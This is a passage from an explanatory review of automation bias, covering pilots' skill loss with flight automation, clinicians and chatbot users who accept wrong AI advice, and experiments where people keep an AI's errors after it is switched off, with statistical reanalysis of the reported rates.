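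Every two minutes or so, Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time when they had the flight management computer and 5 per cent when they did not. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and needed more stall warnings to resolve the airspeed fault (0.76). The researchers suggest that these pilots had lost skill because they had fallen out of the habit of following the flight. This would support Bainbridge and would mean that attentive supervision offers some protection. But the correlations come from 16 people at one point in time. Some pilots may make more errors simply because they are less attentive, whatever their history with automation.

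### Is it the automation?

Casner and colleagues had no scores for the same pilots from years earlier, so these results don't show how much skill the pilots lost. They measure what Trattner calls the tool-removal cost. There is still good reason to suspect a real loss. The pilots averaged 17,844 flight hours and reported spending 27 per cent of that time, or roughly 4,800 hours, in aircraft without a flight management computer. It is hard to believe that they never learned to follow a chart. For younger pilots, who may have far fewer such hours, a poor result could equally mean that they never fully acquired the skill. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring results on hand-flying may not hold if airlines cut back on initial training.

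Other researchers have found more decline in hand-flying skills. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) linked airline pilots' manual handling to how much they had recently flown. Casner and colleagues describe the skill deficiencies found in both that study and their own as a degree of "rustiness" that led to few operationally significant errors. In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) compared short-haul and long-haul pilots who flew an instrument approach by hand. The long-haul pilots strayed further from the correct path, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

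Comparisons like these make it likely that practice matters, but they don't isolate the effect of automation. Long-haul pilots fly different aircraft from short-haul pilots and make fewer landings a month, so they would get less practice even without an autopilot. Pilots who often choose to fly by hand may do so because they are good at it. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and handling during arrival or approach, but with 16 pilots they could easily have missed one.

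Accident reports are even harder to interpret. In January 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg. According to the account that Mosier quotes, the crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same setting meant 3,300 feet per minute. The autopilot did what its setting required, and the crew seem to have misunderstood the mode. The crash is therefore at best a doubtful case of accepting bad advice, though people often attribute it to overreliance on automation. In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew stalled the aircraft, which crashed into the Atlantic. Casner's results with false airspeed suggest that other experienced pilots would also find such a failure difficult, but they don't show whether pilots from before automation would have found it easier.

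An accident report also covers only the crew that failed, not the crews who caught the same fault or the crashes that automation prevented. Researchers can widen the sample with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a database of incidents run by NASA. But as MITRE's *Lessons Lost*, a review of automation-related accidents, points out, reporting to it is voluntary. So the number of reports depends on what pilots notice and choose to report as well as on what happens. Accident and incident reports are useful for finding out how people and automation can fail together, but they can't show how often this happens or whether long use of automation has made pilots worse.

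### Repeated errors and retraining

None of these experiments tested whether people repeat an aid's errors once it is gone. Skitka's could not have shown this even with an unaided test at the end, because she spread the aid's six wrong prompts evenly over different kinds of event, which left the students no consistent mistake to pick up. The aid would have to err in the same way every time, for example by always announcing slightly too soon that one gauge had reached its red zone. The researchers could then switch it off and see whether students still pressed the button too soon. Casner did take away his pilots' aids, but he had not first given them a biased aid whose mistakes they could copy. Their missed descents and unset courses look more like the result of lost practice, or of attention that was slow to return. One session can't distinguish between these explanations, since a pilot who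 forgot to consult the chart on the first approach without the computer might have remembered by the fifth.

The studies also provide little evidence on whether retraining restores skill, because none of them retrained pilots and then retested them. Casner's study provides a discouraging hint, since pilots who at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training handled the three faults no better than the others. He and his colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar failures and doesn't prepare pilots for unfamiliar ones. They are more hopeful about frequent practice of navigation and diagnosis, and cite evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain such skills. They also propose that pilots monitor the automation more actively, but doubt that people can stay attentive to a system that seldom fails.

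Regulators have acted without a controlled trial. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert that encouraged airlines to promote manual flying when appropriate. Australia's Civil Aviation Safety Authority discusses the "automation paradox" in its guidance for pilots, *Safety behaviours* (2021), and calls for training that takes account of what the technology does well and badly. Encouraging manual flying is sensible and inexpensive, but Casner's evidence suggests that it targets the skill pilots retain best. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot and follows the flight director practises handling the controls but leaves most of the navigation to the computer.

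Airlines could get better evidence by building on an existing kind of study. Flight Safety Foundation describes one that used "first look" data from airlines on how pilots fly a manoeuvre without a briefing beforehand. The pilots in that study flew without a flight director, automatic throttles or a computer map. If airlines recorded such flights for the same pilots every year and gave a randomly chosen group of them extra practice, they could measure how fast each skill fades and how much of it practice restores.

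## How often do clinicians and chatbot users accept wrong advice?

Estimates of how often people accept an AI's wrong advice range from about 7 per cent among pathologists to about 80 per cent among people solving reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. The two percentages have different denominators, so much of the gap could appear even if both groups behaved the same way.

### What the percentages measure

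In a 2012 review of automation bias in medicine, Goddard and colleagues proposed counting the cases in which a clinician first judges correctly, then sees wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. This gives a rate of overturned correct answers:

overturn rate = correct judgements changed to wrong ones after wrong advice / judgements considered

Researchers differ in which judgements they include. Suppose a doctor judges 1,000 cases with an aid that is wrong on 100 of them. Alone, the doctor would get 80 of those 100 right, but after seeing the advice they switch to the aid's wrong answer in 40 of the 80. In another 15 cases, the doctor would have made the same mistake as the aid even without its advice.

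| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Overturned answers out of all aided judgements | 40/1,000 = 4% |
| Overturned answers out of cases with wrong advice | 40/100 = 40% |
| Overturned answers out of wrong-advice cases the doctor first got right | 40/80 = 50% |
| All final answers that match the wrong advice, out of cases with wrong advice | 55/100 = 55% |

All four rows describe the same doctor on the same day. If the aid were wrong on 200 cases and the doctor reacted to it as before, the first figure would double to 8 per cent and the other three would not change. A hospital can use the first figure to learn how many new errors a particular aid will introduce. The third better measures how easily wrong advice sways the doctor. The last includes errors the aid did not cause.

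Rosbach and colleagues used the first calculation in their pathology experiment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors in breast imaging, used something close to the fourth, counting how many answers matched the advice in cases where the advice was wrong. Converting one rate into the other requires knowing how often the aid was wrong and how often people would have been right alone.

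### Doctors and faulty aids

Rosbach and colleagues report that the studies in Goddard's review found overturn rates of 6 to 11 per cent in various medical fields. They also credit a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera with the estimate that wrong advice from a decision aid makes an incorrect clinical judgement 26 per cent more likely. If that is a relative increase, a doctor who would otherwise misjudge 20 cases in 100 would misjudge about 25.

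*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites an older study of real patients whose heart tracings a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10 per cent led to unnecessary treatment with drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting.

Rosbach's own rate falls within Goddard's range. The 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with the AI's help, having judged the same 20 images alone two weeks earlier. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 cases, or about 7 per cent, an expert who had been right alone was wrong when the AI was wrong too. In 29 cases, the AI's correct estimate led an expert to correct an earlier mistake.

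By this count the AI did slightly more harm than good. Yet the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. Both can be true because a small move from 27 to 23 per cent can turn a right answer into a wrong one, while a large improvement from 80 to 60 leaves the estimate above the 25 per cent threshold. There were 19 overturned answers with the time limit and 19 without, but the estimates in those cases were further from the truth when time was limited.

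The 7 per cent may be too high a measure of the AI's influence, because nobody estimated the images a second time without the AI. Pathologists are known to disagree on this task, and one who says 27 per cent one week could easily say 23 a fortnight later without any advice. Such inconsistency probably explains some of the 38 changes and some of the 29.

Rosbach and colleagues separately measured anchoring, meaning how much the AI's number influenced every estimate. A pathologist who moves from 60 to 50 because the AI suggests 40 shows anchoring but doesn't count among the 38, because both estimates are above the line. The AI's number had a weight of 0.44 in the final estimates overall, 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This difference suggests that the experts could partly tell good advice from bad, but a second look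 at the image could also explain some of it. When a first estimate is far off, a second one will often be nearer the truth, and therefore nearer a good AI estimate, even if the expert ignores the AI. The study had no group that looked twice without AI, so it is hard to know how much of either weight is due to the advice.

The effect looks much larger in mammography. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal to highly suspicious. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting the grades, but the researchers had chosen them. The suggestions were all correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

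| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point gap in the first row, between 80 per cent correct with right suggestions and 20 per cent with wrong ones, combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. Diagnostic Imaging reported that Dratsch and colleagues did not measure how well the radiologists did without the supposed AI, so the size of each effect is unknown. If the inexperienced radiologists would have graded 60 per cent correctly alone, for example, then right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and wrong suggestions lowered it by 40.

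The middle column shows that all three groups gave a wrong grade about a fifth of the time when the AI suggested the correct one. The main set had 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions, so the rates in the table imply that inexperienced radiologists graded roughly 62 per cent of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 71 per cent. Somebody who accepted every suggestion would have graded 70 per cent correctly. The less experienced radiologists followed most of the wrong suggestions, but they would still have done better by accepting every suggestion, because they lost more by departing from right ones than they gained by rejecting wrong ones.

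An aid that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases is also far less reliable than the systems hospitals use, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The radiologists' grades had no consequences for patients. The experiment is good evidence that wrong advice can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a screening clinic.

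Doctors also accept wrong advice from chatbots. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. The researchers left the recommendations unaltered for one group and inserted errors into three of the six for the other.

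The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5 and 76.1 per cent of cases respectively. If these averages cover all six cases, they probably understate the harm done by the flawed advice, which appeared in only three. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the physicians with flawed advice would have scored about 28 points lower on the other three. Some of them may not have read the flawed advice, since only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

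Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, but some were told it came from an AI and others that it came from a human expert. The advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both groups. Part of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be the ordinary risk of taking advice from anyone who seems competent.

### Does expertise protect people?

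In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. The contrast is even sharper in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, once with an AI and once without. The mammography study had no such unaided comparison. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 63 per cent as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 23 per cent when they saw the AI's mark. Moderately experienced readers went from 60 to 47 per cent, while very experienced readers stayed at 63 per cent. The 30 readings per group in each condition are too few to rule out a modest effect on the experts, but an effect as large as the one on novices seems unlikely.

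Rosbach and colleagues also found that the AI's estimates had less influence on more experienced pathologists. This is probably because experts usually have their own answer to compare with the AI's, and can recognize a harmless feature when the AI marks one.

This advantage may disappear when the aid misses something, because the expert has no mark to examine and reject. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without an AI's prompts. For cancers the AI had failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71 per cent without the prompts and 39 per cent with them. The readers were used to this kind of image, but the researchers had chosen a set with unusually many AI errors. Skitka's students also kept missing unannounced events even after training, so omission errors seem harder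 to guard against than commission errors.

Some evidence suggests that doctors are less easily swayed by AI when seeing their own patients than in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and there was no significant difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. The researchers call this compelling evidence that the doctors did not directly adopt what the chatbot wrote. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but it is weaker evidence about how doctors respond to wrong advice. If the chatbot was mostly right and agreed with what a doctor would have written anyway, the doctor could accept everything it said and the notes would look the same.

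Other research on experts is inconsistent. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that some researchers observed automation bias and others found little or none, even among specialists using similar systems. They blame the inconsistency on poorly described tasks and too few tests with the systems' intended users. Expertise seems to reduce commission errors in a person's own field, but it may not prevent omission errors.

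### People with a chatbot

The 80 per cent figure comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

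In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. They followed its advice 92.7 per cent of the time when it was correct and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones.

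Wrong advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, much less than a reader might expect from "80 per cent followed wrong advice". This is partly because people did not consult the chatbot on every question, and partly because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Someone who would have written 10 cents unaided counts as having followed wrong advice if the chatbot also says 10 cents, even though it didn't change their answer.

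Averaged over correct and wrong advice, people with the chatbot got about 51 per cent of questions right, some 5 points more than people without it. A chatbot that was wrong half the time still helped slightly, because people alone got more than half of these hard questions wrong. But it also raised confidence more than it should have, to an average of 77 per cent, compared with 65 per cent without it. People's confidence did not differ significantly with the number of wrong answers the chatbot gave.

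Shaw and Nave call what happened "cognitive surrender", where a person adopts the AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and no longer works out their own. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, where the person keeps control of the reasoning. They argue that AI now acts as a third system of thought alongside intuition and deliberation. A summary by Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents AI as equal in influence to the other two.

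The accuracy figures show that people's answers depended heavily on what the chatbot told them, but not that people had stopped thinking. A participant could read the chatbot's explanation, try to check it and miss the mistake, because it is one that people find hard to spot. That participant would look the same in the data as one who simply pasted the answer. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, and that those who did better on a short intelligence test were less likely to. The intelligence test result fits either explanation, since better reasoners might be more inclined to check the answer or just better at checking it.

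People taking the Cognitive Reflection Test get no credit for saying they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people would still decline to answer when an AI's answer was available. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would probably make up an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

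In the first experiment, people left 36 per cent of questions unanswered when they had no AI and 6 per cent when they could consult it. A repeat with pre-recorded wrong answers gave 44 and 3 per cent. The later experiments also recorded how many answers were correct, which makes it possible to work out what replaced the missing "I don't know". These are the results for people who received no bonus for accuracy:

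| Experiment | AI advice | "I don't know" | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2 | None | 17% | 28% | 55% |
| Study 2 | On request | 1% | 10% | 89% |
| Study 3 | None | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| Study 3 | On request | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| Study 4 | None | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| Study 4 | Shown automatically | 1% | 7% | 92% |

In Study 3, the share of wrong answers rose by 47 percentage points. Thirty of those points came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and 17 from people who would otherwise have been right. The split in Study 4 was similar. An overturn rate would count only the second group, because it measures how often people abandon a correct answer. It would miss people who didn't know the answer and now believe a false one. They may be the more typical chatbot users, since people often ask chatbots about things they don't know.

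In Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 2, people who were offered no bonus answered 28 per cent of questions correctly if they had no AI and 10 per cent if they could consult one. Their confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it. Bonuses and penalties for accuracy made people rely on the AI less, but most of the effect remained.

There may have been fewer "I don't know" answers partly because the AI gave participants who wanted to finish quickly something to type. Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants only a small flat fee, and counted blank answers and random typing as declining to answer. But wanting to finish quickly can't explain why fewer answers were correct, or why people were so confident in them.

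### Why trick questions do not measure everyday accuracy

To test whether people defer to an AI, researchers need cases in which it is wrong. When the AI is right, someone who copies its answer gives the same response as someone who works it out independently. Marcoccia and colleagues could tell the two apart because they chose questions that the AI gets wrong. Because of that choice, the 9 per cent accuracy of their chatbot users cannot be used to estimate how often chatbot users are right in general.

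The everyday rate depends on how often the chatbot is wrong as well as on how often people believe it:

accepted errors per answer consulted = share of answers that are wrong × share of wrong answers that people accept

If a chatbot is wrong 5 per cent of the time and users accept four-fifths of its wrong answers, they will accept a wrong answer 4 per cent of the time. If it is wrong 50 per cent of the time, the figure is 40 per cent, assuming users don't become more suspicious. They probably would, so multiplying an acceptance rate from one experiment by an error rate from another gives only a rough estimate. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" answers decline as much when the advice is usually right.

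The trick questions also make deference look more foolish than it was. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would fail on. In the conditions with a bonus, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining to answer was free, so it paid to answer whenever the chance of being right was above one half. Participants who thought a chatbot would know the colour of a film costume more often than not were therefore right to answer. That belief was not absurd. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, all of them failed on the hardest one but were frequently right on the rest.

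The loss of correct answers is better evidence of overreliance than the fall in "I don't know" answers. Many of the people who would have answered correctly without the AI presumably remembered something of the film, and the advice contradicted their memory. Such a conflict should make people less confident, yet average confidence rose.

### When people reject good advice

Relying too little on AI is also a problem. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues described "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid using it, even when it forecasts better than a human. Medical Economics reports that roughly 75 per cent of studies on the subject find some aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. That figure is a share of studies, not decisions, so it can't be compared with an overturn rate. But the finding about experts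 suggests that one reason they resist wrong advice may be that they resist advice in general. Rosbach and colleagues similarly note that the experienced pathologists in their study may have underused the AI when it was accurate.

If an experiment gives people only wrong advice, someone who ignores everything the AI says will get a perfect score for resisting it, so the results can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness. The Dratsch experiment is better evidence of skill because it included both good and bad suggestions. Very experienced radiologists resisted far more of the bad suggestions than novices did and accepted about as many of the good ones.

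Doctors may also fail to benefit from a chatbot that outperforms them. Sánchez reports a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, had a median score of 76 per cent, and those with only conventional resources had 74. GPT-4 by itself scored 92. The physicians evidently made little use of what the model could offer, though the trial did not establish why. They may have dismissed correct suggestions, or asked such poor questions that they never saw them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance.

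The best evidence that following an AI can help comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. According to Sánchez, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and their reading workload was 44 per cent lower. Radiologists in both groups correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died of breast cancer.

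This result is compatible with the British eye-tracking study, in which readers missed more of the cancers that the AI had also missed. If an AI fails to mark 10 of every 100 cancers, and readers catch 32 percentage points fewer of those because they rely on it, they miss about 3 more cancers. If its marks also help them catch 4 percentage points more of the other 90, they catch nearly 4 more, which makes up for the loss. The women whose cancers the AI missed are still worse off than they would have been without it, so omission errors are worth studying even when a trial is a clear success overall.

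Sánchez suggests that AI helps in screening because it points radiologists to a particular spot they can check with little effort, whereas checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. The trials did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people followed fewer wrong answers when checking was easy.

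### No test after the aid

None of these experiments shows whether people keep making the AI's errors without it. Rosbach's pathologists worked unaided only before they saw the AI's estimates. Dratsch's radiologists had suggestions throughout, and Marcoccia and colleagues compared people who had the AI with people who never did. In their second and third experiments, Shaw and Nave gave each participant one question without the chatbot at a random point in the series, so some people must have answered it after taking bad advice. But Shaw and Nave used that question as a baseline. It would also be a poor test of bias inheritance, because someone who wrongly answers 10 cents unaided may have learned it from the chatbot or made a common mistake on their own.

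Rosbach's design could test for bias inheritance with only a few changes. The AI would err in one direction during the aided round. After another two-week wait, the experts would estimate new images without the AI, as would a comparison group that had practised without it.

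## Do people repeat an AI's errors after it is switched off?

Some people do, at least for a few minutes. The best evidence comes from Vicente and Matute, who gave people an AI that always made the same mistake, took it away, and counted how often people went on making that mistake alone. The studies of clinicians and chatbot users did not include this test. Vicente and Matute also chose a mistake that people rarely make on their own, so anyone who repeated it had probably picked it up from the AI. With the bat-and-ball problem, a wrong answer may come from either the chatbot or the person.

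### The task

Participants looked at pictures that supposedly showed human tissue. Each was a square of 2,500 dark pink and light yellow cells, scattered at random. Participants had to decide whether the patient had "Lindsay Syndrome", a disease Vicente and Matute made up. A sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and negative if it had more light cells. (For half the participants, the colours were swapped and everything else was reversed to match.) Before starting, participants had to get at least five out of six practice samples right.

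In the main task, the share of dark cells was 80, 70, 60, 40, 30 or 20 per cent. A sample with 40 per cent dark and 60 per cent light cells, which Vicente and Matute call a 40/60 sample, was negative because fewer than half its cells were dark. Participants in the AI group saw a label above each sample, "POSITIVE" in orange or "NEGATIVE" in blue, which they believed came from an AI. The label was right for five of the six types of sample, but 40/60 samples were always labelled "POSITIVE", as if the threshold for the disease were between 30 and 40 per cent dark cells instead of 50.

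The screen showed everything people needed to spot the mistake, since a 40/60 sample has 500 more light cells than dark ones. But nobody told them after each sample whether they or the AI had been right.

### What remained without the AI

Experiment 1 tested only whether people would follow the AI's wrong labels, and had no later phase in which they worked without the AI. It used 169 psychology students and 60 samples, ten of each type. Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.69 for students without it.

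In Experiment 2, 199 adults recruited online classified the same kinds of samples, about half of them with the AI. Everyone then classified another 25 samples without it. While the AI was on, its users misclassified 35 per cent of the 40/60 samples, compared with 6 per cent in the group without it. In the unaided phase, the former AI users misclassified 18 per cent of these samples and the other group 5 per cent, so the gap between the groups fell from 29 percentage points to 13.

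People made more errors on the second five 40/60 samples than on the first five. The 35 per cent is an average across both sets, so the drop when the AI was switched off was steeper than the change from 35 to 18 per cent. Much of the AI's influence seems to have disappeared when its labels were removed, presumably because people had simply been copying them.

The unaided phase also included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which have no correct answer. The AI had never labelled a sample like this. On average, former AI users gave 2.91 of the five the label that the AI had wrongly given to the 40/60 samples, compared with 2.15 in the other group. Guessing would give 2.5, so the error spread to new cases, but only modestly.

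In Experiment 3, half of the 197 participants classified 40 samples with the AI and then 40 without it, while the other half did the reverse. On-screen messages showed when the AI was on or off. The group that began with the AI misclassified 37 per cent of the 40/60 samples while using it and 33 per cent afterwards. The other group had misclassified only 7 per cent before getting the AI, so almost the whole effect remained after the AI was switched off. On the evenly split samples, former AI users gave the biased answer an average of 3.72 times out of five, compared with 2.65 for people who had not yet seen the AI.

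It is not clear why so much more of the error remained than in Experiment 2. People saw ten wrong labels in both experiments, but in Experiment 3 these made up a quarter of all labels instead of a sixth, which may have made the AI's rule easier to pick up. Experiment 3 also has a weaker comparison, because the second group was using the AI while the first group worked alone. Tiredness is unlikely to have raised the error rate in the second phase, though, because the unaided group in Experiment 2 stayed accurate to the end.

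People who first practised alone were no harder to mislead, contrary to Vicente and Matute's expectation. Once the AI was switched on, this group misclassified 37 per cent of the 40/60 samples, the same as people who had used it from the start. They had just classified ten such samples with 93 per cent accuracy, so being able to do the task did not stop them from following wrong labels. Practice might still help people recover once the AI is gone, but testing that would have required a third phase without the AI.

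### Did people know the AI was wrong?

In Experiment 2, 58 per cent of the AI group reported afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's recommendations. In Experiment 3, 80.7 per cent of participants did. Scientific American reported that people kept the AI's bias "despite" noticing errors, a word that makes the effect sound almost involuntary.

Experiment 2 doesn't show that people who noticed the AI's mistakes went on to repeat them, because the 42 per cent who noticed none could have made all the errors. Experiment 3 is better evidence. If both groups noticed errors at similar rates, about 19 per cent of the people who began with the AI noticed none. Even if those people misclassified every 40/60 sample in the unaided phase, they would account for only 19 of the 33 percentage points, so some people who had noticed the AI's mistakes must have repeated them. They may not have recognized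 the pattern, since someone can notice an odd label or two without realizing that the AI gets every sample of that type wrong.

In the first two experiments, people who made more errors also rated the AI as more helpful and more accurate. Vicente and Matute take this as a sign that trust leads people to accept an AI's advice. But participants gave these ratings after the task, so adopting the AI's errors could instead have raised their ratings. Someone who has adopted the AI's rule will think the AI accurate, because by that rule it was never wrong. In Experiment 3, the correlation between errors and ratings was close to zero.

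### Worse judgement or a different threshold?

A person could misclassify 40/60 samples because they have become worse at telling them from 60/40 samples. Or they might see the difference as well as ever but need fewer dark cells before they call a sample positive. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, has a separate measure for each. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart, and the criterion (c) is how far they lean towards one answer:

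d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here H is the share of 60/40 samples that a person correctly calls positive, and F is the share of 40/60 samples that they wrongly call positive. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell the two kinds of sample apart. A negative c means they lean towards calling samples positive.

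Vicente and Matute did not calculate these measures, but the average error rates from the unaided phase of Experiment 2 are enough for a rough illustration:

| | Former AI users | People who never had the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 samples wrongly called negative | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 40/60 samples wrongly called positive | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 3.0 | about 3.5 |
| Criterion (c) | about −0.57 | about −0.12 |

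For the former AI users, H is 0.98 and F is 0.18. The corresponding z values are 2.05 and −0.92, which give a d′ of 2.97 and a c of −0.57. Both groups could tell the samples apart very well. They differed mostly in their criterion, which was further towards the AI's label among people who had used the AI.

Even the small difference in sensitivity may come from averaging over people who behaved very differently. Suppose everyone's sensitivity (d′) was still 3.5, and four-fifths of the former AI users performed exactly like the other group, but the remaining fifth had shifted their criterion so far that they called 70 per cent of 40/60 samples positive. The group as a whole would then misclassify 18 per cent of 40/60 samples and about 2 per cent of 60/40 samples, as in the table. Calculating d′ from those averages would give about 2.9 instead of 3.5.

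Former AI users seem to have differed widely in how often they made the error. The standard deviation of their error rate on 40/60 samples was 0.31. Each person judged five of these samples, so if everyone had had the same 18 per cent chance of getting each one wrong, the standard deviation would have been about 0.17. The headline finding that humans inherit AI biases may therefore misdescribe the typical participant. More probably, most people stopped making the error almost at once and a minority went on making it often. The data are public, so this would be easy to check.

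A shifted threshold should also slightly affect other samples. If people now call a sample positive when at least about 40 per cent of its cells are dark, they should make fewer mistakes on 60/40 samples, which are now further from the threshold, and more on 30/70 samples, which are now closer to it. The unaided results of Experiment 3 fit this pattern. Former AI users misclassified 1 per cent of 60/40 samples and 5 per cent of 30/70 samples, while people who had not yet used the AI misclassified 4 per cent of 60/40 samples and almost no 30/70 samples. The AI had labelled every 30/70 sample correctly, so the extra errors there can't be copies of its mistakes. These differences are small, and Vicente and Matute did not test them separately.

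People may also have leaned towards "positive" because the AI made the disease look common. In Experiment 2 it called 40 of the 60 samples positive when only 30 were. Someone who believed the labels would think positive samples were twice as common as negative ones, and could reasonably answer "positive" more often when unsure. For a person with a d′ of 3.5, the reasonable shift in criterion would be about 0.2 (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3.5). The groups differed by 0.45, so this belief could explain some of the shift, but probably not all of it.

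### Medical students

*Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning* (Vicente, Matute and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 86 medical students did the same task, half of them with the AI. Students who had the AI misclassified 35 per cent of the 40/60 samples while using it and 26 per cent after it was removed, compared with 1 per cent in both phases for students who never had it. The AI group also gave the biased label to 76 per cent of the evenly split samples, compared with 39 per cent in the other group. The AI influenced these students even though medical students might take a diagnostic exercise more seriously than people who answer surveys online, and so might check the labels more carefully.

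| Experiment | Errors on 40/60 samples with the AI | Errors after it | Errors without any AI so far | Share of the gap that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicente and Matute, Experiment 2 | 35% | 18% | 6%, then 5% | 45% |
| Vicente and Matute, Experiment 3 | 37% | 33% | 7% | 87% |
| Vicente and colleagues | 35% | 26% | 1%, then 1% | 74% |

The statistical tests in the medical study overstate how certain the results are because, as Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out, they treat each answer as independent, although every student gave several. The 43 former AI users judged five 40/60 samples each, and the test counted these as 215 independent answers. This hardly affects the main result. In the worst case, each student would have made the error either every time or never, and the rates would correspond to about 11 of the 43 former AI users and at most one of the 43 others. That difference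 would still be very unlikely to occur by chance.

The correction matters more for a second result. On the other samples with a correct answer, former AI users made almost no errors in the unaided phase, while the comparison group got 2 per cent wrong. Vicente and colleagues call this a modest "upskilling" effect and conclude that the AI was a good mentor on some cases and a bad one on others. With so few errors in either group, the benefit is uncertain. Even if it is real, it need not involve any new skill. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues note that shifting a single threshold could improve answers to some kinds of case and worsen answers to others.

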